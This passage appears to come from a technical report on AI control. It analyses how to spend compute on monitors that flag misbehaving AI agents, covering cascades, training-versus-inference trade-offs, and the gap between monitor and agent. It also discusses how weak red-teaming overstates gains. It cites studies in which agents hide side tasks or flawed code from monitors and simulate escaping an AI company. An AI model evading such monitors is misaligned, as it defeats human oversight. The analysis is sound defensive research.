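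Adding earlier tool calls improved both GLM-5.2's TPR and its FPR. Adding the rest of the transcript nearly doubled the cost again for very little further improvement. GPT-5.4-mini did worse on both rates with the full transcript, at more than three times the cost. Sonnet's TPR and FPR both fell. Because the judges answered only yes or no, there was no threshold to adjust, so these figures can't show whether Sonnet became a worse monitor or was just less willing to flag. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences may be noise.

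Giving a monitor less input can make it more expensive to run. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $6.79 per 1,000 calls when it saw only a general policy and the proposed call, but $4.20 when it also saw the user's request. These figures include both input and output, so Opus must have written more when it didn't see the request.

In the running example of a million actions a day, GLM-5.2 would cost $3,220 a day when given the earlier tool calls and $6,010 when given the full transcript. Human reviews cost $5,000 a day, so the choice of context alone can determine whether the monitor costs more than the reviewers.

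### Other uses for the same operations

Suppose the 8-billion-parameter monitor reads the 10,000-token trace and answers immediately, which takes 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. Allowing it 30,000 tokens of reasoning raises the total to 6.4 × 10¹⁴. The developer could use those operations in at least three other ways.

| Monitor | How it uses 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per case | Average tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
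| Small model, long reasoning | 8 billion parameters; reads 10,000 tokens and writes 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Larger model, immediate answer | 32 billion parameters; reads 10,000 tokens | 10,000 |
| Small model, repeated runs | 8 billion parameters; reads 10,000 tokens once and writes ten analyses of 3,000 | 40,000 |
| Cascade | The small model answers at once on every case; a 480-billion-parameter model does the same on the 5% it finds doubtful | 10,500 |

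If long reasoning beats only the small model's immediate answer, the developer has learned only that using four times as much compute helps. Long reasoning needs to be compared with the other three rows.

Using a larger model is a strong alternative to adding reasoning at a strict threshold, where Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning usually lowered a classifier's TPR. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models trained with more compute also score higher at any inference budget. Larger models gain more per token on hard, long tasks, but smaller models benefit more on easy tasks. The best use of compute might therefore differ between short commands and long traces.

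*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures the quality of agents' solutions on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times for every loss. Making ten times as many independent attempts gains exactly 400 points, because the larger batch is ten times as likely to contain the best attempt. This gain is a useful baseline for repeated runs. One longer run gains more than the baseline at first and less later, and once it gains less, the tokens are better used on separate runs.

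But choosing the best attempt requires some way to recognise it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance plateaus as runs get longer, while the benefit of parallel runs is limited because the agent struggles to pick the right answer from those it has produced. A monitor has the same difficulty when its runs give ten conflicting verdicts on one trace, and averaging the verdicts helps only if the runs make different errors.

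There may be no single best way to use extra compute. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared several methods on eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems, generating more than 30 billion tokens, and found that none was best across all of the models and problem sets.

### Why benign traffic sets the cost of a cascade

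Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the compute that a cascade's first and second stages use on one case, and let *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ be the shares of attacks and benign cases that reach the second stage. With π as the share of cases that are attacks,

average compute = *c*₁ + [π × *s*ₐ + (1 − π) × *s*ᵦ] × *c*₂.

In the running example, a first stage that passes on 5% of benign actions sends about 50,000 of them to the second stage. Even if it also passes on all twenty attacks, they make up only 0.04% of the second stage's work. Average compute therefore depends almost entirely on how often the first stage passes on benign actions.

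A test set with many attacks overstates the cascade's average compute. Suppose that half the test cases are attacks, and that the first stage passes on 90% of these and 5% of the benign cases. The second stage then reads 47.5% of the test set. The cascade in the table would appear to use 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per case, more than seven times its real average, and a developer might reject it for using too much compute. Measuring compute on benign traffic and TPR on attacks avoids this error.

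The real average can also change from day to day. If a new project makes 10% of benign actions look doubtful instead of 5%, the average for the same cascade rises by three quarters, to 11.2 × 10¹⁴. It also rises if the doubtful traces are longer than average, which seems likely because a long trace contains more that could look suspicious.

Kramár and colleagues tested cascades on prompts to Google's Gemini models in January 2026 to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage was a probe that reads activations the model has already computed while processing the prompt, so it needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier. The cascades classified prompts with low probe scores as harmless and those with high scores as attacks, and sent only the prompts in between to a second model for a yes-or-no verdict.

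With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second model, the cascade had a lower test loss than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the inference cost. The probe costs almost nothing, so Flash ran on about one prompt in fifty, if those prompts were of average length. A cascade can do better than its second model because the probe classifies the clear cases, including some that the second model would get wrong. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the second model made the loss worse. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second model than Flash at every cost, even though Kramár and colleagues left Pro's thinking tokens out of its cost.

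The test loss is a weighted average of error rates in which one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The cascade's lower loss could come from fewer false alarms, more detections or both, so the loss doesn't give the change in TPR at a fixed FPR. Flash alone flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, three times the budget in the running example. Most of the error bars also overlap. There is good evidence that the cascade matched Flash at a small fraction of the cost, but weaker evidence that it was more accurate.

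Matching inference compute also leaves out the work of building each monitor. Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to try about 2,500 probe designs but tried only eight alternative prompts for the language model. None of the eight was significantly better, so the difference in effort may not have mattered here, but it could in another comparison.

### What larger budgets did for AI agents

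The largest body of evidence on extra inference compute concerns AI systems that solve tasks, not monitors. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, ranging from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

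Each model attempted each task ten times, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting everything it read and wrote. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the attempts it learned after each answer whether it was right. When the text grew too long, the model's own summary replaced the earlier part. The paper also reuses AISI's results on 71 short hacking challenges, with ten models and up to 50 million tokens, and on one long simulated attack, with five models and up to 100 million tokens.

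The table compares scores at the highest budget with scores at the budget that published evaluations typically use. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Change in token budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
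| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's total gain is nearly as small as HealthBench's, but its budget rose by only 37%, while HealthBench's rose 625-fold. The starting budget matters just as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro from increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table shows much smaller gains for both because it starts at higher budgets.

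AISI also estimated how token budgets affect models' 80% time horizons on narrow cyber tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

This sevenfold rise doesn't mean that a monitor would become seven times better with 20 times the compute. Longer tasks take more tokens because they contain more work, and a low budget can stop an agent halfway through a task it is able to do. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from the benefit of reasoning more about the same task. A monitor reads a trace of fixed length, so once its budget covers the whole trace, extra compute can help only by letting it reason more about that trace.

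AISI explains the uneven results by suggesting that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. For example, an agent can run its code and retry when a test fails, or try an exploit to see whether it works. A model giving medical advice on HealthBench has no such test, and all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on Humanity's Last Exam support the explanation, because larger budgets added 15.5 points when models found out whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they did not. HealthBench is weaker support because McFadyen and colleagues note that its flat scores could also come from their setup or from the model that graded the answers.

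Monitoring by reading text alone is closer to HealthBench, or to Humanity's Last Exam without feedback. The monitor can reread the trace and reconsider, but nothing in the trace confirms that a suspicion was correct. A monitor with tools could rerun the tests that an agent reported as passing, or look up who owns the server the agent sent a file to. But it has no comparable way to check whether the agent's user had permission to send the file. Extra compute will therefore probably help much more with some attacks than with others, and a single average TPR would hide the difference.

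The scoring in these benchmarks also favours extra compute in ways that don't apply to a monitor. McFadyen and colleagues credit a model from the moment it first submits a right answer, even if it later submits a wrong one, so their curves can never fall. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. A monitor has to give one score, and its TPR at a fixed FPR can fall as it reasons for longer.

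Parallel runs were also scored generously, because a task counted as solved if any run solved it. Under this rule, splitting the same total budget over ten runs raised results from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. A monitor could likewise flag a case whenever any of ten runs flags it, but false alarms would then add up across runs, as they do across the steps of a trace. The developer would have to raise the threshold to compensate, which would lose some of the gain. Even under the generous rule, three of the newer models did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten short ones.

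### Plotting detection against compute

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown argued that single benchmark numbers hide trends in both capability and safety, and proposed plotting performance against compute instead. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues more narrowly that a score at one fixed budget is enough if performance levels off early, but less useful if performance is still rising at high budgets.

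For a monitor, the plot would show TPR at a chosen FPR against average compute per benign case. Longer reasoning, repeated runs, larger models and cascades would each have a curve, and the developer would reset the threshold at every point. If the curves cross, the best monitor depends on the compute budget, which a comparison at one budget can't show.

Such plots usually have a logarithmic compute axis, which can make expensive gains look cheap. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that a straight line on such a chart means compute must grow exponentially for steady progress. Suppose the monitor in the running example costs $500 a day, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points of TPR, or one more attack caught per day. Catching the first extra attack costs another $4,500 a day and catching the second costs another $45,000, but the two steps look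 identical on the chart. Printing the daily cost under the axis would make the difference obvious.

The curves also need to cover some of the same budgets. Forethought's example is a chart of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The low-compute version of o3 used more than ten times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the high-compute version more than 1,000 times as much. Readers could not compare the two models at the same budget. The same would happen if a developer tested a small monitor only with short answers and a large one only with long reasoning.

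Each point should show the compute a monitor used, not just its limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating an answer, long before it ran out of tokens. A monitor with a limit of 30,000 reasoning tokens may likewise stop after 3,000. Plotting it at 30,000 would overstate its reasoning tokens tenfold and hide that it never reasoned for longer.

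McFadyen and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are "protocol-dependent", because they change with the feedback a model gets, the number of answers it may submit and how its budget is divided between runs. A monitor's curve depends in the same way on its prompt, its tools and the rule for combining its scores, which is a reason not to rely on any such curve too much. If the curve is flat, extra compute may not help with the task, or a poor prompt may have kept the monitor from using it well.

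A single score depends on the protocol just as much as a curve does, so going back to one wouldn't avoid the objection. The better response is to publish the protocol with the curve, try the same number of prompts for every monitor, and repeat the comparison with at least one other prompt. If longer reasoning beats the larger model with one prompt but loses with the other, the developer doesn't yet know which is the better use of compute.

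## Converting extra inference compute into equivalent model capability

Suppose a small monitor catches 30% of attacks at a 1% FPR, and 42% with 30 times as much inference compute. Whether that 12-point gain is large depends on how well a better model would do. If the next larger model catches 43% with standard compute, the extra compute helps nearly as much as switching models, but if it catches 80%, switching helps far more. To quantify this, the developer can test monitors of increasing capability with standard compute, then find the capability level at which they catch as many attacks as the small monitor does with extra compute.

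### A ladder of monitors

The idea comes from research on techniques that improve a model after training, such as giving it a calculator or asking it to reason step by step. These techniques are difficult to compare because five points on a maths benchmark may be harder to gain than five points on a knowledge test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts each improvement into training compute. For a model trained with compute *C*, the paper measures performance with and without the technique. It then estimates *C*′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

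Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5. In one, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model picked the best. With this technique, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. The technique also multiplied inference compute by 200.

For a monitor, the performance to match is the TPR at a chosen FPR. The figures in this example are invented:

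| Training compute (operations) | Inference compute per case | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Standard | 30% | 10% |
| 10²⁵ | Standard | 45% | 20% |
| 10²⁶ | Standard | 60% | 32% |
| 10²⁴ | 30 times standard | 42% | 12% |

The first three rows are the rungs of the ladder. Let *T* be the small monitor's TPR with extra compute, *T*₁ and *T*₂ the TPRs of the first two rungs, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ their training compute. If *T* lies between *T*₁ and *T*₂, then on a straight line between the rungs

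gain in orders of magnitude = log₁₀(*C*₂/*C*₁) × (*T* − *T*₁) / (*T*₂ − *T*₁).

At a 1% FPR, the small monitor covers 12 of the 15 points between the rungs, so the gain is 0.8 orders of magnitude, or 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times the training compute. At a 0.1% FPR, it covers only 2 of 10 points, so the gain is 0.2 orders, or about 1.6 times. A developer could truthfully advertise the 6.3-fold gain to a team that would get only the 1.6-fold gain because its review budget requires a 0.1% FPR.

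Both figures depend on the straight line. Without it, the results show only that the gain is between 1 and 10 at each FPR, because the small monitor falls between the first two rungs both times. A straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of TPR/(1 − TPR), gives similar gains of 6.5 and 1.8. Errors in the TPRs matter more. If the small monitor's 12% is off by up to two points in either direction, its gain at a 0.1% FPR could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5.

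Even with a gain of 6.3, giving the smallest monitor extra compute is less efficient than using a larger monitor. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the rule of thumb that the compute for a single inference is close to the square root of the compute for training. The 10²⁵ monitor would then use about 3.2 times as many operations per token as the smallest one. It catches 45% of attacks with that much compute, while the smallest monitor needs 30 times its standard compute to catch 42%. A developer who can use the larger monitor should do so. The conversion is more useful when the developer can't, for example because it trusts only the smaller model to report on the monitored system.

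### What to hold fixed

The ladder is one of several ways to summarise performance that changes with spending. In July 2026, METR published a taxonomy of such measures for AI agents, in which expenditure can mean money, tokens or time. Five of them need no comparison with people and carry over easily to monitors:

| Measure | Meaning for a monitor | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | TPR at a set compute budget per case | TPR is still rising at high budgets |
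| Score at the plateau | TPR once more compute hardly helps | TPR never levels off |
| Expenditure at fixed score | Compute needed for a set TPR | The monitor can't reach that TPR |
| Returns to expenditure | Points of TPR per tenfold increase in compute | The curve has no consistent shape |
| Expenditure-adjusted score | TPR after subtracting the cost of reaching it | Nobody agrees what a detection is worth |

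The ladder method uses the first measure to place every rung. It then applies the third measure to training compute, by fixing the TPR at 42% and finding how much training compute would have reached it. The developer could also apply the third measure to inference compute, by finding how much the small monitor needs to match the second rung's TPR of 45%. If the small monitor's TPR levels off at 43%, no amount of inference compute will bring it to 45%.

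The last measure requires a dollar value for each detection. In the earlier example of a monitor that costs $500 a day, each tenfold increase in spending catches one more attack. If the organisation values each extra detection at $10,000, increasing spending is worthwhile up to about $4,300 a day. At a daily cost of *x* dollars, spending one more dollar catches 1/(*x* ln 10) more attacks, which are worth less than a dollar once *x* passes 4,343.

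METR's other measures compare an agent with a person, for instance by estimating what a person would have to spend to reach the same score. For a monitor, a ladder of other monitors is a better comparison because the developer might really use one of them. Comparing a monitor with people can greatly overstate its value. A team that read the million daily actions at random would have to read 420,000 of them to find 42% of the attacks, which costs $2.1 million a day at $5 a review. No organisation would do this, so a monitor that finds the same share of attacks doesn't really save that money.

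How the developer collects the points also affects the result. METR notes that scores from different moments of one long run are comparable to scores from separate runs only if the agent works the same way whatever budget it expects. A monitor interrupted after 1,000 tokens of a 30,000-token analysis may have read only half the trace, whereas one told to finish within 1,000 tokens would have gone straight to the suspicious steps. If the developer uses interrupted runs as the standard-compute results, the rungs will be too low, and the developer will overestimate the gain from extra compute.

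### Published exchange rates

There are several estimates of how much inference compute can substitute for training compute. If a developer could apply one of them to a monitor, they could skip the ladder and save a lot of work.

| Estimate | Extra inference (orders of magnitude) | Equivalent training (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson: most language tasks | 1 to 2 | About 1 |
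| Villalobos and Atkinson: reasoning in sequence, or tasks that split into easier parts | 2 to 3 | About 2 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson: answers that are cheap to check | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| Rule of thumb for AI models in general | 1 | 0.7 |
| MIRI fellowship project: science questions, as stated | 1.4 | 1 |
| MIRI fellowship project: science questions, from its token counts | 1.16 | 1 |
| Invented monitor at 1% FPR | 1.48 | 0.8 |
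| Invented monitor at 0.1% FPR | 1.48 | 0.2 |

Villalobos and Atkinson base their ranges on five techniques. They fitted curves to data on four of them, including search in the board game Hex and repeated attempts at programming problems. The programming results come from AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs for each problem. If a test suite can check every candidate, adding inference compute keeps improving performance over about six orders of magnitude. If the system may submit only ten candidates, performance levels off, and extra inference compute can replace at most one order of magnitude of training compute, which takes 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Monitoring is closer to the second case, because the monitor has no way to check which of its analyses is right.

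The fifth technique was step-by-step reasoning, which is how a monitor usually uses extra compute. Villalobos and Atkinson found too little data to estimate a trade-off for it.

Their figures also use a different baseline from the ladder's. In their AlphaCode example, the small model makes up for one order of magnitude less training compute by using 1.5 orders more inference compute than the larger model, which is 3 orders more than the small model ordinarily uses. A developer who wants to know how much 30 times the compute will improve a small monitor needs the 3-order figure, which is much less encouraging.

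The rule of thumb counts each order of magnitude of inference compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. This figure is in the middle of earlier estimates, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. For 30 times the inference compute, the rule predicts a gain equivalent to about 11 times the training compute, regardless of the FPR or the kind of attack. In the invented example, this prediction would be almost twice the true gain at a 1% FPR and seven times the true gain at 0.1%.

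In a fellowship project at MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, the same rate as the rule of thumb. The evidence is a comparison on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. To score 70%, the best models in one band of training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while those in a band ten times higher needed 111,300. That is a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25.

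Even the 1.16 estimate is imprecise, because each band of training compute is half an order of magnitude wide. The models in the two bands could differ by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 orders, so one order of training compute could be equivalent to between 0.8 and 2.3 orders of inference compute. The estimate also counts tokens rather than operations, and larger models use more operations per token. If the square-root rule holds, the models with less training compute used only about 4.5 times as many operations as the others, or 0.66 orders more. The true figure is probably higher, since Ruiloba Portilla also finds that developers increasingly train small models on more data than the standard recipe suggests, which narrows the difference in operations per token.

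Ruiloba Portilla reports one result on a task that resembles reading an agent's trace. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models in one band of training compute needed about ten times as many tokens to match models in a band ten times higher. This rate is better than most in the table, but it comes from a coarse grid of scores with little data in each cell.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses the method Davidson and colleagues proposed to measure a gain. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their training compute, then estimates from the curve how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely successor, which was trained to reason. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three maths and science benchmarks, and for similar pairs of Claude models, the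 gains centred on 10 times but ranged from 1 to 100 times.

That tenfold gain combines the effect of training a model to reason with the effect of letting it reason for longer. In the Claude models the two contributed about equally, so longer reasoning alone was equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in training compute, and it used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. A developer who compares a reasoning monitor with an older model that doesn't reason would measure both effects and might attribute both to inference compute. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined.

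None of these estimates limits false positives. They come from benchmarks that score right answers, and a monitor can get more answers right while catching fewer attacks at a strict threshold. This happened with the safety classifier that Chegini and colleagues trained when it reasoned before classifying. Its gain from reasoning would have been above 1 if the monitors on the ladder were compared by accuracy, but below 1 if they were compared by TPR. A published exchange rate can help a developer decide which compute budgets to test, but the developer has to measure the gain with a ladder of monitors at the FPR the reviewers can handle.

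### Whether better models and more compute improve the same thing

The conversion treats capability as a single scale, and assumes that training compute and inference compute both move a model up it. Results from *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that look for misbehaviour, only partly fit this assumption, because models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). If the models had differed only in capability, those that missed fewer cases would also have raised fewer false alarms, so much of the difference between them was in how readily they flagged. Comparing TPRs at the same FPR removes this difference if every monitor gives graded scores.

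Converting extra compute into equivalent model capability doesn't remove differences between kinds of attack. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, monitors looking for sycophancy and bias missed many cases whichever prompt they were given, and raised few false alarms. On a mixed test set, a larger model could improve detection in this category while longer reasoning improves it in another, and the two would look equivalent if their total scores matched.

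Newer AI agents improve in ways that extra compute may not reproduce. McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress between model generations into three parts: solving tasks that older models couldn't, solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, and solving them in a larger share of attempts. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six benchmarks analyzed and were more reliable on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. An older model could make up for lower token efficiency by using more tokens, but a larger budget may not help with tasks it never solves.

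The developer can check for this by comparing which attacks each monitor catches. On 200 shared attacks, the smallest monitor would catch 60, the middle one 90, and the smallest with extra compute 84. If the middle monitor also catches nearly all of the 24 additional attacks caught with extra compute, then extra compute does have a similar effect to using a larger model. If the middle monitor catches only five of them, the two improvements have little in common. The gain of 6.3 would still be correct for the totals, but the developer couldn't use it to determine which attacks remain uncaught.

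Training compute is also an imperfect label for the rungs. Davidson and colleagues recommend using models from one family, each trained as efficiently as possible, because differences in architecture or data otherwise get counted as compute. In their own estimates, step-by-step reasoning had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks with data from Google's PaLM models, but between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks with data from another family. The largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, so it was easy to match. Few developers will have three well-matched models at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, so it is often clearer to name the rung and say that the small monitor with 30 times the inference compute catches almost as many attacks as the next model in its family.

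### Flat, uneven and short ladders

If larger models hardly improve on a task, any improvement from extra compute converts into a huge gain. Suppose the three rungs caught 30%, 31% and 32% of attacks. If extra compute raised the small monitor's catch rate from 30% to 32%, its gain would be 100, although it would catch only two more attacks in every hundred. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain may simply mean that more training doesn't help.

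*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measures how skill at oversight depends on general ability, using games in which one model tries to get past another. The paper describes skill as flat until a model has enough general ability to play the game, then rising linearly, then flat again once the model plays as well as possible. A ladder of models is informative only if the models are on the rising part. Even the 2-billion-parameter monitor of Pramod and colleagues did well on harmful goals split into small requests, so a ladder built on those traces could be close to the upper plateau.

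Scores can also fall as you move up the ladder. Davidson and colleagues found that a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion on Aqua, a set of algebra questions. Because the fitted line sloped downwards, the formula turned an improvement from step-by-step reasoning into a gain of 0.05, as if the model had lost 95% of its training compute. Monitors have the same problem. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than the cheaper Flash. If the rungs in the invented example had TPRs of 30%, 45% and 40%, a TPR of 42% would match two points on the ladder, with gains of 6.3 and 40.

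The ladder has no model above its top rung to compare with. If another setting raised the small monitor's TPR to 90% at a 1% FPR, extending the straight line would give a gain of 10,000, and extending the line in log-odds would give about 90,000. Davidson and colleagues had the same difficulty with Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on scientific text. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on a hard maths benchmark, which supports a gain of more than 67. A fitted line put the gain at 1,700, and at 1.2 million when the model also answered each question many times and chose its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. For a monitor that beats every rung of the invented ladder, the data show only that the gain is more than 100.

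### One gain for every task and every starting point

Minerva's gain of 1.2 million fell to 6 on an easier set of maths problems, with the same training and the same voting. Ruiloba Portilla also found that gains varied by task when comparing two open models from OpenAI. The larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller on scientific programming from the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller gained at least as much on a test of customer-service agents. A monitor's gain could easily vary as much between kinds of attack, such as password theft and subtle sabotage of code, so the developer should calculate the conversion separately for each kind. An average can hide this variation, because gains of 100 on one kind and 1 on another average 10 on a logarithmic scale, even though no attack in the test set would have a gain near 10.

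The gain from extra inference compute also depends on the starting model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes improvements that help networks of every size from improvements whose benefit depends on the amount of compute. According to Davidson and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning typically helps larger models more. In the invented example, 30 times the inference compute might raise the middle monitor's TPR from 45% to 60% at a 1% FPR, equivalent to 10 times the training compute, while the smallest monitor gains the equivalent of only 6.3 times. The conversion factor therefore depends on whether the starting model or the target performance is fixed. It is 6.3 for a developer starting with the smallest monitor, and 10 for a developer who needs a TPR of 60% and can reach it with a tenth of the training compute.

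The gain doesn't grow evenly with inference compute either. A gain of 0.8 orders of magnitude from 30 times the compute averages 0.54 per tenfold increase, but most of it may come from the early increases in compute. A developer who tested only the 30-fold budget can't tell how large the gain would be at 5 or 300 times the compute.

### The gap between the monitor and the monitored model

The ladder compares the small monitor with other monitors on a fixed set of attacks. It does not measure the agent being monitored. Suppose the smallest monitor watches an agent trained with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times its own training compute. Finding that extra inference compute is worth 0.8 orders of magnitude of training compute does not show that it narrows the gap between monitor and agent from 2 orders to 1.2. The agent may be much better than the monitor at writing code and no better at hiding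 what the code does.

Engels and colleagues tested this separation between general ability and skill at oversight. They took general ability from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers, and gave each model separate Elo ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game. In a game where one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it, stronger opponents won more often because they more often produced a flaw that worked. Once they had a working flaw, they were no more likely than weaker models to get it past the overseer. In a debate game, overseers' skill rose with their general ability, while opponents' skill stayed constant.

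On the rising part of the curves, write the monitor's skill as *a*ₘ + *b*ₘ*g*ₘ and the agent's as *a*ₐ + *b*ₐ*g*ₐ, where each *g* is a general rating. The agent's advantage is

(*a*ₐ − *a*ₘ) + *b*ₐ(*g*ₐ − *g*ₘ) + (*b*ₐ − *b*ₘ)*g*ₘ.

The general gap, *g*ₐ − *g*ₘ, appears only in the middle term. Unless the two slopes are equal, the outcome also depends on how capable the monitor is. Suppose the agent's slope is 1, the monitor's is 0.5, and they start with equal chances. If both gain 400 general points, the gap stays the same, but the agent's advantage grows by 200 points and the monitor's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. The outcome also depends on the game. For a model 400 general points above its first overseer, Engels and colleagues calculate that even the best chain of increasingly strong overseers would succeed 52% of the time in debate and 9% in a simulated escape from an AI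 company.

Still, the gap in general ability between agent and monitor can be informative. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watched. When the monitor couldn't read the agent's reasoning, the ratio between their time horizons seemed to predict how often the side task went undetected. But a time horizon measures general ability, so a detection equivalent can't be converted into one. With extra inference compute, a monitor could catch as many attacks as a model with 6.3 times its training compute and still have the same time horizon.

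The agent can use more inference compute too. By the rule of thumb, 30 times the inference compute would be equivalent to about one order of magnitude of training compute for an agent, slightly more than the 0.8 orders the monitor gained. Subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless, because the agent's figure is for solving tasks and the monitor's is for catching attacks. The agent's extra compute can also help the monitor. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that agents that reasoned longer tended to be easier to monitor when the monitor could read their reasoning.

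That result may not hold at a strict FPR. The paper scores each monitor by multiplying its TPR by the share of benign cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% scores 0.64, while one with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 1% scores 0.59. In the running example, the higher-scoring monitor would raise 200,000 false alarms a day.

To learn about the gap between monitor and agent, the developer has to vary both. The developer would test each monitor on the ladder on attack traces from agents trained with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, resetting the threshold on each agent's benign traces. If detection depends only on the gap in training compute, the smallest monitor should catch the same share of the middle agent's attacks as the middle monitor catches of the largest agent's. The developer would also test the small monitor with extra compute against each agent. If its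 gain is 0.8 orders of magnitude against the weakest agent and 0.1 against the strongest, the extra compute helps least against the agent that most needs monitoring.

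## How weak red-teaming overstates the gain

In the last section's example, extra compute raised a small monitor's TPR from 30% to 42% at a 1% FPR. Both figures hold only for the attacks in the test. If testers chose those attacks because the small monitor missed them at standard compute, a change that only shifted the monitor's weaknesses to other attacks would look like an improvement.

### Frozen attacks and adaptive testers

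A frozen set is a fixed collection of attack traces that a developer runs through every monitor. An adaptive red team is a group of testers, human or AI, who choose their attacks separately for each monitor. A frozen set can be difficult, and it can be given a misleading name. For example, Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite known requests for help with cyberattacks and called the result "adaptive red teaming", but they built the set once and used it for every classifier.

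Fixed sets of difficult attacks are still useful because they can reveal differences between monitors that plain attacks don't. Gemini 2.5 Flash and one of Kramár and colleagues' probes each missed 8.6% of plain attack prompts, but Flash missed 21% of the rewritten ones and the probe missed 42%. The two ran at different false-positive rates, so their thresholds may explain part of the gap. The team also says its methods did little against adaptive attacks.

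Defences often perform much worse against attacks adapted to them than against fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences for agents that read text containing malicious instructions. Some defences that stopped most of a benchmark's fixed attacks let through up to half of the attacks chosen against them. Research on image classifiers has a longer history of such results, and in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts such tests as a baseline but warns that they don't cover attackers who know the defence and adjust to it.

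These papers are about whether a defence works at all. Comparing two monitors adds another problem, because a frozen set can favour one of them.

### Attacks chosen against one monitor favour the other

Let *D*(*m*, *a*) be the detection rate of monitor *m* on attack type *a* at a fixed FPR. The FPR depends only on benign traces, so each monitor keeps its threshold when the attacks change. Call the monitor with short reasoning *S*, the one with long reasoning *L*, and the attack type that *S* catches least often *a*₀. If testers find *a*₀ and reuse it against *L*, they measure

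reused gain = *D*(*L*, *a*₀) − *D*(*S*, *a*₀).

If each monitor faces its own worst case instead, they measure

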